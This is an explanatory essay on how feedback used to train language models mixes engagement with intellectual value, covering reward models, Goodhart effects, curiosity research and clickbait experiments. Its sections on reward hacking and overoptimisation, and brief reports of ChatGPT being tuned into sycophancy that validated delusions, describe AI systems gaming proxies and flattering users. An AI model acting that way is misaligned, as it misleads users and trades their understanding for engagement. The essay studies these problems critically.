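# Separating intellectual value from engagement in the feedback that trains language models

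## What feedback do language models learn from, and what should it measure?

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing, and that stage of training rewards likely text whether or not it would make a good answer. Developers correct for this afterwards, largely with feedback, which consists of records of how people reacted to the model's answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

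A *feedback signal* is any record of human reaction that developers use to train or select a model. These reactions are sensible to learn from because readers tend to like answers that help them, but readers also like praise, colourful writing and some suspense. The signal is normally a single choice, click or number that combines all these causes, so it is hard to tell how much of it reflects what the reader gained.

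Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. A plain answer explains that sunlight is a mixture of colours and that air molecules scatter short wavelengths far more than long ones, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky while most of the red travels straight on. It adds that light at sunset looks red because it crosses much more air and loses most of its blue on the way, and then it ends. Another answer calls the question brilliant, describes sunlight crashing into an ocean of air and bursting into blue, and never explains why the sky is blue and not red. It ends by offering to reveal "one surprising fact" about the sky. That fact might be a good one, but the answer could have included it instead of only offering it. For example, air scatters violet even more strongly than blue, and the sky looks blue partly because human eyes respond weakly to violet.

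### How a choice becomes training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from text and trains it further on a broad set of ideal responses. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

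Developers can't pay people to rate every response in that loop, so they collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Most of these judgements are *preference data*, records of which of two or more answers a person thought was better. Choosing the better answer is much easier than writing one, and the machine-learning researcher Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason the method works so well.

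To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the plain sky answer a score of 2 and the vivid one a score of 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose the plain answer. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95.

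The reward model's scores are poor at first. Training corrects them using a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the plain answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the vivid one, and the larger penalty leads to a larger correction. Once the scores predict people's choices reasonably well, they replace human ratings, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly.

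Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so a score has no absolute meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure. The answer a person chose only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and, as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

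The other feature is that the feedback compresses many influences into a single number. The influences Lambert lists in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject are helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the interface. If 73 raters choose the plain sky answer for its clarity and 27 choose the vivid one for its charm, the reward model receives a difference of 1 but not the raters' reasons.

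### Where the feedback comes from

Some training needs no human feedback. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, and other language models now supply many of the judgements that people once gave. An explanation for a curious stranger is harder to check automatically, because a program can test the facts more easily than whether the stranger understood them. For such answers, developers still rely on human feedback, which they can get from three sources.

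Companies hire raters, usually through specialist vendors, and give them written instructions. The rater reads a conversation, compares two answers and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Some early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but developers generally reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The feedback therefore reflects the judgement of trained raters who followed a guideline and, in many cases, didn't want the answer themselves.

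It is tempting to think of this as the sober source and of users as the excitable one. The instructions matter more than the payroll, though. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, and the annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. (How well raters do when the instructions ask for something more substantial is a separate matter.)

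Users give **explicit reactions** when they press a thumbs-up, add a heart or write a comment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback appeals to companies because it is free, fits their commercial interest in satisfied and active users, and could help tailor a model to each person. By comparison, Lambert puts the price of a small contract for paid preference data at about $500,000.

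A rater chooses between answers, but a user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one. The reward model therefore has to estimate the chance that this answer on its own would draw the reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such a model at Meta from heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received. The training data marked every other message as a zero, so an excellent answer whose reader closed the app without reacting got the same label as a useless one. Han and colleagues call the reactions practical proxies for satisfaction, not direct measures of it.

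Users' behaviour also provides feedback, even when they don't mean to rate anything. Nie and colleagues recorded whether the user sent another message within ten minutes; Han and colleagues mention the mood of the next message and whether the user comes back the following day. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in the content of follow-up messages, such as a request for clarification. Training on that content improved results on short questions that researchers had designed, but not on longer, more complex ones.

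One advantage of behaviour over stated reactions is that politeness does not distort it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) gives the example of a customer who gives up courteously. Their kind words look like approval, even though they bought nothing. Consequences that nobody could see at the time, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, may also surface later. The paper concedes that behaviour is itself a biased signal.

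For the two sky answers, the records might look like this:

| Source | What the developer stores | Plain answer | Vivid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Which answer the rater chose | Likely winner if the instructions stress explanation | Likely winner if the instructions stress engagement |
| Explicit reaction | A thumb, a heart or nothing | Most likely nothing | Most likely nothing, with somewhat better odds of a heart |
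| Behaviour | Whether another message follows, and what it contains | No message: the user has the answer and leaves | "Yes, tell me" |

These entries are guesses about a typical user. Another user might well thank the model for the plain answer and ask a follow-up question about sunsets on Mars. But no column in the table records whether the user could now explain why the sky is blue, which is what a teacher would want to know.

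### Engagement, satisfaction and intellectual value

Feedback could measure engagement, satisfaction or intellectual value. *Engagement* is how much people use something, in clicks, time, messages or return visits. *Satisfaction* is a person's own report that something was good or worth the time. *Intellectual value* is what a reader gains in true beliefs, understanding or the ability to reason and decide, whether or not they notice.

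Engagement, satisfaction and intellectual value can differ. Someone may scroll through short videos until one in the morning and then consider the evening wasted. A cook who asks whether rice left out overnight is safe after reheating may thank a chatbot for saying that heat kills everything, but the answer is false, since some of the toxins that bacteria leave in rice survive cooking. A student stuck on one line of algebra may learn the whole method from a sentence that takes five seconds to read, while a friend spends an hour on rumours about a celebrity's divorce and learns nothing reliable. A gripping history book can score highly on all three measures, and because they can coincide like this, a high score on one is easy to mistake for a high score on another.

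Companies' own statements can blur the difference between engagement and usefulness. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts less weight on time spent or clicks than on whether users leave having done what they came for, and adds that less time in the product often means it worked. The same statement counts daily, weekly and monthly return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits measure engagement, and treating them as evidence of usefulness needs an argument. There is also some dispute about whether OpenAI's practice matches its statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to raise interaction rates. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted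 friend is, someone people return to for the good it does them and not out of compulsion. That seems right as a goal, but counting return visits can't show which of these reasons brought people back.

Intellectual value is the hardest of the three to define. Some people equate it with gaining true beliefs, such as the belief that air scatters blue light. Others emphasize understanding, the ability to connect facts and handle a new case, because a reader can repeat the phrase "Rayleigh scattering" without knowing why sunsets are red.

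Economists usually value information by the decisions it improves. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses this standard and values a belief by the expected payoff of the best action available to the person who holds it. By this measure, explaining why the sky is blue is worth almost nothing to most people, because it won't change what they do. Another view is that fruitful ideas are valuable, including some that turn out to be wrong. In the 1860s the physicist John Tyndall attributed the sky's colour to fine particles suspended in the air. Air looks blue even without such particles, but Lord Rayleigh's theory of scattering grew out of that line of work.

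The disagreement matters in practice because each view calls for a different test: a factual quiz, an unfamiliar problem, a record of later decisions, or a wait of some years to see what results. Fruitfulness takes far too long to appear to be used as a training signal.

### Why a good proxy can go bad

Developers can't measure the intellectual value of a conversation directly, so they use a *proxy*, something they can measure that usually goes along with it. The standard warning, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This happens because the correlation between the proxy and intellectual value describes the answers a model gives now. Training changes which answers it gives and favours whatever raises the score, including answers that were too rare to affect the correlation.

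In a numerical example from Gans, a model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is weighted 60% on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, on which the good answer scores 0.2, the mediocre one 0.3 and the bad one 1.0. The bad answer therefore gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one. Before training, the reward still looks excellent, because the bad answer is so rare that the correlation between reward and true acceptability is about 0.88. Average acceptability at that point is 0.743.

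Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one; a smaller λ means harder optimisation. At λ = 0.05, average acceptability rises to about 0.86 because probability shifts from the mediocre answer to the good one, so a developer who stopped there would be right to report a success. At λ = 0.005, it falls to about 0.55. As λ approaches zero, the model produces only the bad answer, and acceptability falls to 0.4. Gans reports the starting point and the limit; the values in between follow from the same formula.

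*Reward hacking* means raising the score that training rewards without doing what the score was meant to measure. How bad it gets depends on the errors in the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors. Further optimisation is then useless, and in worse cases it lowers the quality it was supposed to raise.

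In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a language model against a reward model affects the quality of its answers. Human judgements cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for straying far from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the original model.

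However, the gold model was only a model of people's choices, so the experiment measured the gap between a reward model and the preferences behind it. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", which points to a second gap, between those preferences and what people gained. Better reward models narrow only the first gap. If most people pick the sky answer that promises a surprising fact, a flawless reward model will score it higher too.

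## Why do people want information that does not help them?

Many readers would ask for the "surprising fact" about the sky, even though it won't change anything they do. Standard economics doesn't easily explain why. In the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory, people seek information only for its *instrumental value*, which is how much it improves their decisions. Valid information is then useless at worst, since anyone can ignore it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes behaviour that doesn't fit this theory. People go to some trouble for celebrity gossip, and many turn down a free medical test that they could accept by ticking a box.

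People sometimes seek information that does not help them, so developers cannot judge usefulness from what users click on and ask for alone. How inaccurate these signals are depends on what else people want.

### Curiosity as a felt gap

Loewenstein (1994) gives an influential answer in *The psychology of curiosity*, describing curiosity as a kind of deprivation, a bit like hunger, that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. Loewenstein wanted to explain four features of curiosity that earlier theories had neglected: it is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behaviour, and tends to disappoint when satisfied.

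People have to notice that they don't know something before they want to know it, and most of what they don't know never bothers them. In *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, Golman and Loewenstein (2014) distinguish *latent* questions, which a person could ask but hasn't thought of, from *activated* ones, which have some of the person's attention. An *information gap* is an activated question that the person can't yet answer. Someone who has never wondered which US state lies furthest east doesn't miss the answer. If they are asked, guess Maine and are told that they are wrong, they will probably want to know. (It is Alaska, because some of its islands lie across the 180th meridian.) In Loewenstein's review, people who were told after each of three guesses that it was wrong were more curious than people who were told about all three together.

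So a writer can make readers want a piece of information and then offer to provide it. A *teaser* does this by announcing the information and withholding it.

The theory also implies that people need to know something already, or they can't see what is missing. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang and colleagues gave people 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). Participants rated how confident they were that they knew the answer and how curious they were to see it. Curiosity was highest at moderate confidence and lower at both ends. More curious participants were also more willing to spend time or tokens to see the answer. Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, list several replications, but FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020), in *The seductive lure of curiosity*,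 call the wider evidence on how the size of the gap affects curiosity very inconsistent. Some studies find that people are most curious when they feel close to the answer, and others when they know least.

### Three reasons to want an answer

Golman and Loewenstein turned the idea into a formal model, which the 2021 paper develops and tests. It describes a person's state of mind by the questions they have in view, the probability π they give to each possible answer, and an attention weight w for each question. A latent question has a weight of zero. The utility u(π, w) says how good it is to be in that state, and the desire D for an answer is the expected utility after learning it minus the utility before. This difference splits exactly into three parts:

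D = D_IV + D_C + D_MA

*Instrumental value*, D_IV, is the standard economic motive. If g(s) is what a person gains from a course of action s, it compares the best choice they could make knowing the answer A with the best they could make without it:

D_IV = Σ π(A) · max g(s | A) − max g(s | no answer)

The sum runs over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. *Curiosity*, D_C, is the gain from the change in belief alone, with attention held where it was. Here π_A stands for the person's beliefs after learning A:

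D_C = Σ π(A) · u(π_A, w) − u(π, w)

*Motivated attention*, D_MA, arises because news draws attention to itself and so moves the weights from w to w_A. That is welcome if the news is pleasant to think about and unwelcome if it isn't:

D_MA = Σ π(A) · [u(π_A, w_A) − u(π_A, w)]

Golman and colleagues give the example of an employee deciding whether to read a manager's evaluation. Reading it would help her improve. It would also end the discomfort of not knowing what it says and make her think about something she may enjoy or dread.

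To get predictions, the model needs a particular utility function. Apart from any money or goods at stake, each activated question contributes

w × (average pleasantness of the answers − H), where H = −Σ π(A) · log π(A)

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Measured in bits (using logarithms to base 2), it is one for a fair coin toss, two for four equally likely answers, and zero once the person knows the answer. H has a minus sign because uncertainty is unpleasant, in proportion to the attention it gets. Curiosity therefore equals the attention weight multiplied by the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. It can't be negative, since answers reduce uncertainty on average. The model accounts for the refused medical tests through motivated attention, which can be negative.

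That minus sign is an assumption, and a lot rests on it. People who read detective stories pay for uncertainty.

### What draws attention to a question

In the model, people pay more attention to a question when its importance, salience or surprise is greater. A question has *importance* when the person's utility depends a good deal on the answer, whether or not they can do anything about it, as with a fan whose team is in the final. *Salience* is how strongly the setting brings the question to mind. A question someone met a minute ago is more salient than one from last week, and a well-timed pause in a conversation also raises salience. *Surprise* is how far new information moves a belief, measured by relative entropy. Learning that something is true after giving it a probability of one in four is a surprise of 2 bits, and learning the result of a coin toss is a surprise of 1 bit. Surprise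 fades as people adapt, but until then it can make them more curious, which may be why storytellers who reveal a character's identity piece by piece hold their readers.

Earlier economic theories that included a desire to resolve uncertainty made it depend only on the probabilities. If two football matches go into extra time with the same odds, those theories predict that a viewer will be equally curious about both. Golman and colleagues predict that the viewer will be more curious about the match they have watched from the start.

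They tested the predictions about importance and salience, and one about pleasant news, in five experiments with 2,361 online workers. The workers were paid by the task, so they could have spent the time it took to get an answer earning money. Two experiments used picture puzzles. Participants who failed the last puzzle could see its solution if they kept clicking "yes" to confirm that they wanted it, without knowing how many clicks it would take. The other three experiments used a test of reading emotions from photographs of faces. To learn their exact score, participants had to do a dull, unpaid three-minute task.

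| Experiment | People | What differed between groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, importance | 838 | Whether the last puzzle usually decided a $2 bonus, or usually didn't | 5.68 against 4.34 clicks, out of 10 |
| 1B, salience | 157 | Offer of the solution at once, or a day later | 4.27 against 3.23 clicks, out of 5 |
| 2A, importance | 470 | A bonus of $1 for a good score, or of $0.05 | 42.3% against 30.9% did the dull task |
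| 2B, salience | 398 | Offer of the score within 15 minutes, or after 24 hours | 45.7% against 37.2% started the task |
| 2C, pleasant news | 498 | An easy test, or a hard one | 58.5% against 43.7% did the task |

The weakest result is 2B, where the overall difference could easily be chance. The difference was statistically significant only among people who responded within an hour of the email (29.7% against 19.1%).

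The puzzle experiments matter most for judging clicks as feedback. Participants knew they had lost the bonus before they could ask for the solution, so the solution had no instrumental value. In experiment 1A, all but 32 of the 475 people who had failed the puzzle clicked at least once. In experiment 1B, 63.6% clicked through to the solution when it was offered immediately and 37.7% when it was offered a day later, although the delay did not change how useful it was.

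### A teaser against a useful question

An example with made-up units shows how attention can lead a reader to choose less useful information. The reader wonders whether the last train leaves before or after the film ends. Both answers seem equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the answer would help them plan the evening, a benefit of 1 unit. They aren't thinking about the question much, so its attention weight is 0.2. Then a teaser asks which of four actors turned down a famous role. The reader has no idea, so the uncertainty is 2 bits, and the question has their full attention, a weight of 1. None of the answers is pleasant or unpleasant to believe, so motivated attention is zero.

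| | Teaser | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Attention weight | 1 | 0.2 |
| Curiosity (weight × uncertainty) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Instrumental value | 0 | 1 |
| Total desire for the answer | 2 | 1.2 |

The reader picks the teaser. But before it appeared, the question about the actors was latent and caused the reader no discomfort. The teaser took the reader from 0 to −2, and the answer brought them back to 0. The answer was worth 2 units only because it removed the discomfort the teaser had created.

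The reader ends up worse off than that suggests. Without the teaser, they would have looked up the train and ended at +1. Because they saw the teaser and had time for only one answer, they end at −0.2, knowing about the actor and still vaguely wondering about the train. The teaser leaves them 1.2 units worse off, but a developer who counts clicks would record it as a success.

Choosing the teaser is reasonable at the time. A reader who resists it and checks the train gains 1 but is left with unsatisfied curiosity, which counts for −2. The total is −1, worse than the −0.2 from choosing the teaser. But if the attention weight on the actors has fallen to 0.1 by the next morning, curiosity about them is worth only 0.2, less than any question with a practical use.

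In the model, a teaser can also leave the reader better off. Suppose the hidden fact is the one about violet light, and the reader enjoys knowing it by 0.5 units at a weight of 1. Raising the question and answering it leaves them at +0.5, better off than if they had never heard of it. Golman and colleagues make the same point about meaningful questions with agreeable answers, and the 2014 paper treats knowledge as a source of utility in its own right, quoting John Stuart Mill on Socrates and the satisfied pig. Anyone using clicks as feedback will have trouble telling the two cases apart, because the curiosity term is the same in both: 2 bits times a weight of 1. Apart from any pleasure they expect in advance, readers are no more drawn to the violet fact than to the one about the actor.

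### Wanting an answer and liking it

In that example the answer at least brought relief. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) found that people will act to resolve an uncertainty even when they expect the result to be bad. Students were left with a set of joke pens, some of which gave a small electric shock. According to Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, they clicked 42% of the pens when they didn't know what a pen would do, and 14% when they did. The sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and pictures of insects produced the same effect.

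Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who resolved the uncertainty said they felt worse overall than people who had faced none. According to Medical Xpress (2016), participants clicked less and felt happier when the researchers had them predict how they would feel about the choice before making it. All these studies used unpleasant or neutral outcomes, so they show that curiosity can override foresight, but not how often it does.

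In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) had people weigh curiosity against a known risk. Participants watched a magic trick, rated how curious they were about the secret, and saw their odds on a wheel of fortune. They could then gamble or decline. A win gave them a chance of learning the secret after the session, and a loss meant they should expect an electric shock. On other trials the prize was food, and the participants had come hungry.

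In the first experiment, with 32 people, the more curious people were, the more often they accepted a gamble at any given odds. To test whether curiosity made people misjudge their chances, Lau and colleagues asked 29 others to estimate the odds before deciding, and found no sign that curiosity distorted the estimates. Another 61 people made the same kind of choice in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active when people accepted a gamble, whether for knowledge or for food.

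FitzGibbon and colleagues explain such results with a distinction from research on addiction. *Wanting* is the pull towards a reward before one has it, and *liking* is the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together, but an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives pleasure. FitzGibbon and colleagues think people can crave information in the same way, as well as judging more calmly that it would be worth having. In one of their examples, players of a gambling game paid to find out how much they could have won, and then felt worse for knowing. Dolan compares this to looking up the price of a house one didn't buy (*Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been*, 2026).

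If the pull is an urge of this kind, it should be stronger when the answer is available immediately. There is some evidence for this, since people were more willing to hear unpleasant things about themselves when they could hear them at once. When a chatbot offers to continue, the answer is available almost immediately. Still, the case for a separate urge is incomplete. Hunger makes food more tempting, and FitzGibbon and colleagues admit that nobody has established which bodily state does the same for information. They also note that a meal ends hunger, while an answer can reveal new gaps and start the search again. This loop can keep a scholar doing research for a whole career, but it can also keep someone following links for an evening.

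Golman and colleagues' account also fits the disappointment that Loewenstein noticed. They propose that attention to a question jumps when the answer arrives, then falls below where it started because there is no longer a range of possible answers to care about. People who don't foresee the drop expect more from the answer than they get.

Curiosity doesn't always feel like deprivation, however. *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious* (Noordewier and van Dijk, 2020) argues that curiosity feels worse when the gap is small and specific and the wait is long, and better when people explore without a fixed target or expect an answer soon. A teaser opens a specific gap, but a chatbot can close it in seconds, so the user may enjoy the brief suspense. If so, the discomfort of 2 in the example above is too high, perhaps by a lot.

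### The case for trusting curiosity

Curiosity also helps people learn. Kang and colleagues found that people remembered answers better when they had been curious about them, and Gruber and colleagues (2014) found that the benefit extended to unrelated faces that people saw while they waited for an answer. A writer who makes readers wonder why the sky isn't violet may help them remember the explanation. But remembering something doesn't show that it was worth remembering, since people also remember things like an actor's career choices.

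Dubey and Griffiths (2020) go further and argue that curiosity is broadly rational. In their account, people are most curious when an answer would add most to the value of what they know. That added value depends on how much they would learn and how likely they are to need it. This would explain the conflicting results about gap size. When familiar items were more likely to come up again, participants were most curious about items they were moderately confident about, because they had little left to learn about the items they knew best and were less likely to need the ones they knew least. When every item was equally likely to come up again, they were most curious about the items they knew least.

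A habit that works well on average can still fail when someone supplies false cues. Dubey, Mehta and Lombrozo (2021), in *Curiosity Is Contagious*, showed 300 people the topics of science questions from Reddit with randomly assigned vote counts. The counts averaged about 2,405 for half of the questions and 24 for the rest. On a scale from 0 to 6, people were 1.23 points more curious about the "popular" questions, and 64.3% of the answers they chose to reveal came from that group. In a second experiment, participants could read the full questions, and the difference shrank to 0.46 points. Part of the effect arose because people took a high count as a sign that the answer would be useful, which is reasonable on a real forum but not when the counts are random.

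Frede and colleagues tested an accurate cue. Their participants took a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana, chose whether to read or skip each of six short chapters, and then took the same quiz again. Before each choice, one group saw a bar showing how much they already knew about that chapter (0%, 33%, 67% or 100%), based on their quiz answers. The control group saw only the topic.

In the first experiment, with 501 people, the bar roughly tripled the odds of reading a chapter when it stood at 33%. In the second, with 511 people who were also warned that another quiz was coming, the bar raised the odds about eightfold at 33% and nearly fourfold at 67%. At 100%, it cut the odds by more than three quarters in both experiments. A teaser, however, works just as well on someone who has nothing to gain.

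The *learning gain*, the difference between a reader's results before and after, did not simply rise with the amount of reading. In the first experiment, the bar led participants to read more at 33% but produced no detectable extra learning. In the second, participants who saw the bar gained 0.56 points (out of a possible three) more than the control group at 33% and 0.27 more at 67%, but the experiment detected no increase in the time they spent on the chapters.

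Something other than the warning about the quiz could explain the difference between the two experiments, because participants were not randomly assigned between them. The main analysis also dropped everyone who read all six chapters or none, which left 235 and 229 people. The bar affected who was dropped (118 people with the bar and 148 without it in the first experiment), so the remaining groups may not be fully comparable. However, an analysis of all the participants in the first experiment produced the same main findings. Both experiments used a single topic, and participants had a one-in-four chance of guessing each answer correctly.

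### Features that could tell the cases apart

Curiosity that leads to something worthwhile and curiosity created by a teaser look the same at the moment of the click, but they should differ before and after it.

The most promising difference is between how much people wanted an answer and how much they liked it. In *Curiosity and Reward*, Marvin and Shohamy (2016) offered people the answers to 69 trivia questions if they would wait 10 to 30 seconds for each. Participants rated their curiosity about each question and their satisfaction with the answer, both from 1 to 7, and tried to recall the answers about a week later. They remembered more when satisfaction exceeded curiosity. In the fitted model, each extra point of curiosity multiplied the odds of remembering by 1.26, and each extra point of satisfaction minus curiosity multiplied them by 1.19. Because curiosity appears in both terms,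 a point of satisfaction raised the odds by 19%, while a point of curiosity, at the same level of satisfaction, raised them by only about 6%.

So the rating that people could give only after seeing the answer better predicted what they remembered. But participants gave both ratings afterwards, when a dull answer may have affected their memory of the question. Recalling a fact is also a limited kind of learning.

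Another test is whether someone still wants the answer the next day. The puzzle experiment showed that salience fades overnight, so if they do, their interest probably doesn't come only from a well-placed hook. This test will miss some useful information, because people also forget to look up things they need, such as train times.

Developers could also use a chatbot's logs to check whether the user brought a question or accepted the model's offer. "Yes, tell me" is weak evidence that the fact was worth having, and an unprompted question about sunsets on Mars is stronger evidence that the explanation of the sky did some good. But good teachers often raise questions that their students would not have asked, and a rule that gave no credit for accepted offers would penalise this kind of teaching too.

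Finally, curiosity that tracks learning should fall when there is nothing left to learn, as it did when Frede and colleagues showed readers a full bar. Checking this requires knowing what the reader already knew, which takes a quiz or something similar. Of these features, only the origin of the question is already in the logs; to measure the others, developers have to ask users something or at least wait a day.

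## What does clickbait research show about hooks, in headlines and in chatbot replies?

News publishers wrote teasers for profit long before chatbots existed, and they recorded what readers did. People usually call these teasers clickbait, but they use the word for three practices that do different kinds of harm.

### Withholding, exaggerating and misleading

A headline writer can *withhold* the fact that would tell readers what the story is, *exaggerate* the story's importance, or *mislead* readers by promising something the story doesn't contain. Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, gives an example of each. "He loves Beatles, menthol cigs..and longs for muscles like Van Damme" withholds Kim Jong-un's name. "The Tragic Real-Life Story of Tom Hanks" exaggerates, since the article rambles through some unsuccessful projects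 and childhood family troubles. The paper's own title is Wasike's example of a misleading headline, because nothing it promises appears in the paper.

Clickbait headlines usually withhold information with a *forward reference*, a word that points to something the reader will see only after clicking. "This" normally refers to something the reader has just seen, but in "this one trick" it refers to something on the next page. The reader learns that there is only one trick to remember, but not what it is.

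Withholding information is the least dishonest of these practices, since a reader who clicks may still get a good article. Exaggerated and misleading headlines tend to waste the click, and they can leave a false belief with people who never click. They are also harder to detect, because an editor can often spot a missing name from the headline alone but has to read the article to check whether the headline is true. The number of clicks doesn't show which of the three practices a headline used.

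### The Upworthy experiments

Much of the best evidence on vague headlines comes from Upworthy, an American site that promoted stories about social issues and became notorious for how it titled them. In one early success, its founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...", and the video drew 17 million views.

*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) analyses the archive of tests that Upworthy ran on its headlines and images from January 2013 to April 2015. For each article, staff usually prepared four or five packages, each combining a headline with an image. Software randomly chose which package a visitor saw in the sidebar and counted the clicks. In the pilot data, the average headline drew a click from only 1.33% of the people who saw it.

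Earlier researchers had mostly sorted headlines into clickbait and everything else. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias instead scored headlines on *concreteness*, which is how easily a reader can picture what the words describe. They used an existing dictionary of about 40,000 English words and two-word phrases that people had rated for concreteness. "Tomato" has the top score of 5, "sound" has 3.7 and "idea" has 1.62. A program averaged the scores of the words in each headline. It skipped common filler words but kept words such as "this" and "she", because writers use them to refer to things they reveal later. It gave every name of a person, place or organisation a 5.

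As a check, 176 people rated 320 of the headlines. Their average ratings correlated with the program's scores at 0.61, which is high enough to compare thousands of headlines but not to judge a single one.

The main analysis compared headlines only if they had advertised the same article with the same image. That left 8,977 experiments containing 35,910 headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias then estimated how a headline's concreteness affected clicks, and let that effect depend on how concrete the headlines in the experiment were on average. For an increase of two standard deviations in a headline's concreteness, the change in the log-odds of a click was

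effect = 0.168 − 0.058 × average concreteness in the experiment

Extra concreteness increases clicks when the average is below about 2.9 and reduces them when it is above, although near 2.9 the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Average concreteness | Share of experiments | Effect of a more concrete headline | Predicted click rates at the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks | 0.91%, against 0.86% for a vaguer headline |
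| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | None detectable | |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks | 1.06%, against 1.17% for a vaguer headline |

These differences are small, 5 clicks per 10,000 views at one end and 11 at the other, but they add up on a site that reached about 50 million people a month, as Upworthy did in 2014. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias had predicted the pattern from information-gap theory and registered their prediction before running the main analysis. A very vague headline gives readers too little to be curious about, and a very concrete one may leave them with no questions.

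A vaguer headline would have done better in about half the experiments, and a more concrete one in fewer than one in eleven. This may reflect Upworthy's audience more than readers in general, since everyone in the experiments was already on a site known for vague headlines.

A hump-shaped relationship would also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results from laboratory and field experiments that compared curiosity headlines with summaries. Curiosity headlines did worse in three, better in two, and showed no difference distinguishable from chance in four. Removing detail from a very concrete summary should make more people want to read on, but removing it from an already vague one should make fewer want to. An experiment that compares a headline labeled "clickbait" with one labeled "summary" could therefore favor either. This explanation is plausible,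 but the evidence for it comes from Upworthy's headlines, not from the nine comparisons. Those comparisons also used different measures, since some recorded clicks and others asked people how much they would like to read the article.

Concreteness is not quite the same as giving information. "Farmer bites tomato, breaks tooth on this" is easy to picture but leaves out what broke the tooth. The name "Zach Wahls" scores 5 for concreteness even for readers who have never heard of him. The experiments show how clicks vary with vagueness, which only partly overlaps with withholding information.

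Within each of these experiments, every headline led to the same article, so the article's value can't explain why one headline got more clicks than another. A model trained on such clicks could learn a good deal about writing headlines but nothing about writing articles.

### What clickbait does to readers

The harm to readers is less certain than clickbait's reputation suggests. In *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, one with people recruited through Facebook advertisements and the other with paid online workers. Older people and people who weren't Democrats had a stronger preference for clickbait. But reading clickbait headlines had no detectable effect on how much information people retained, how much they trusted the media, or how they felt about the other political party. Short experiments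 can't rule out effects that build up over years, but these results count against the idea that each headline does noticeable damage.

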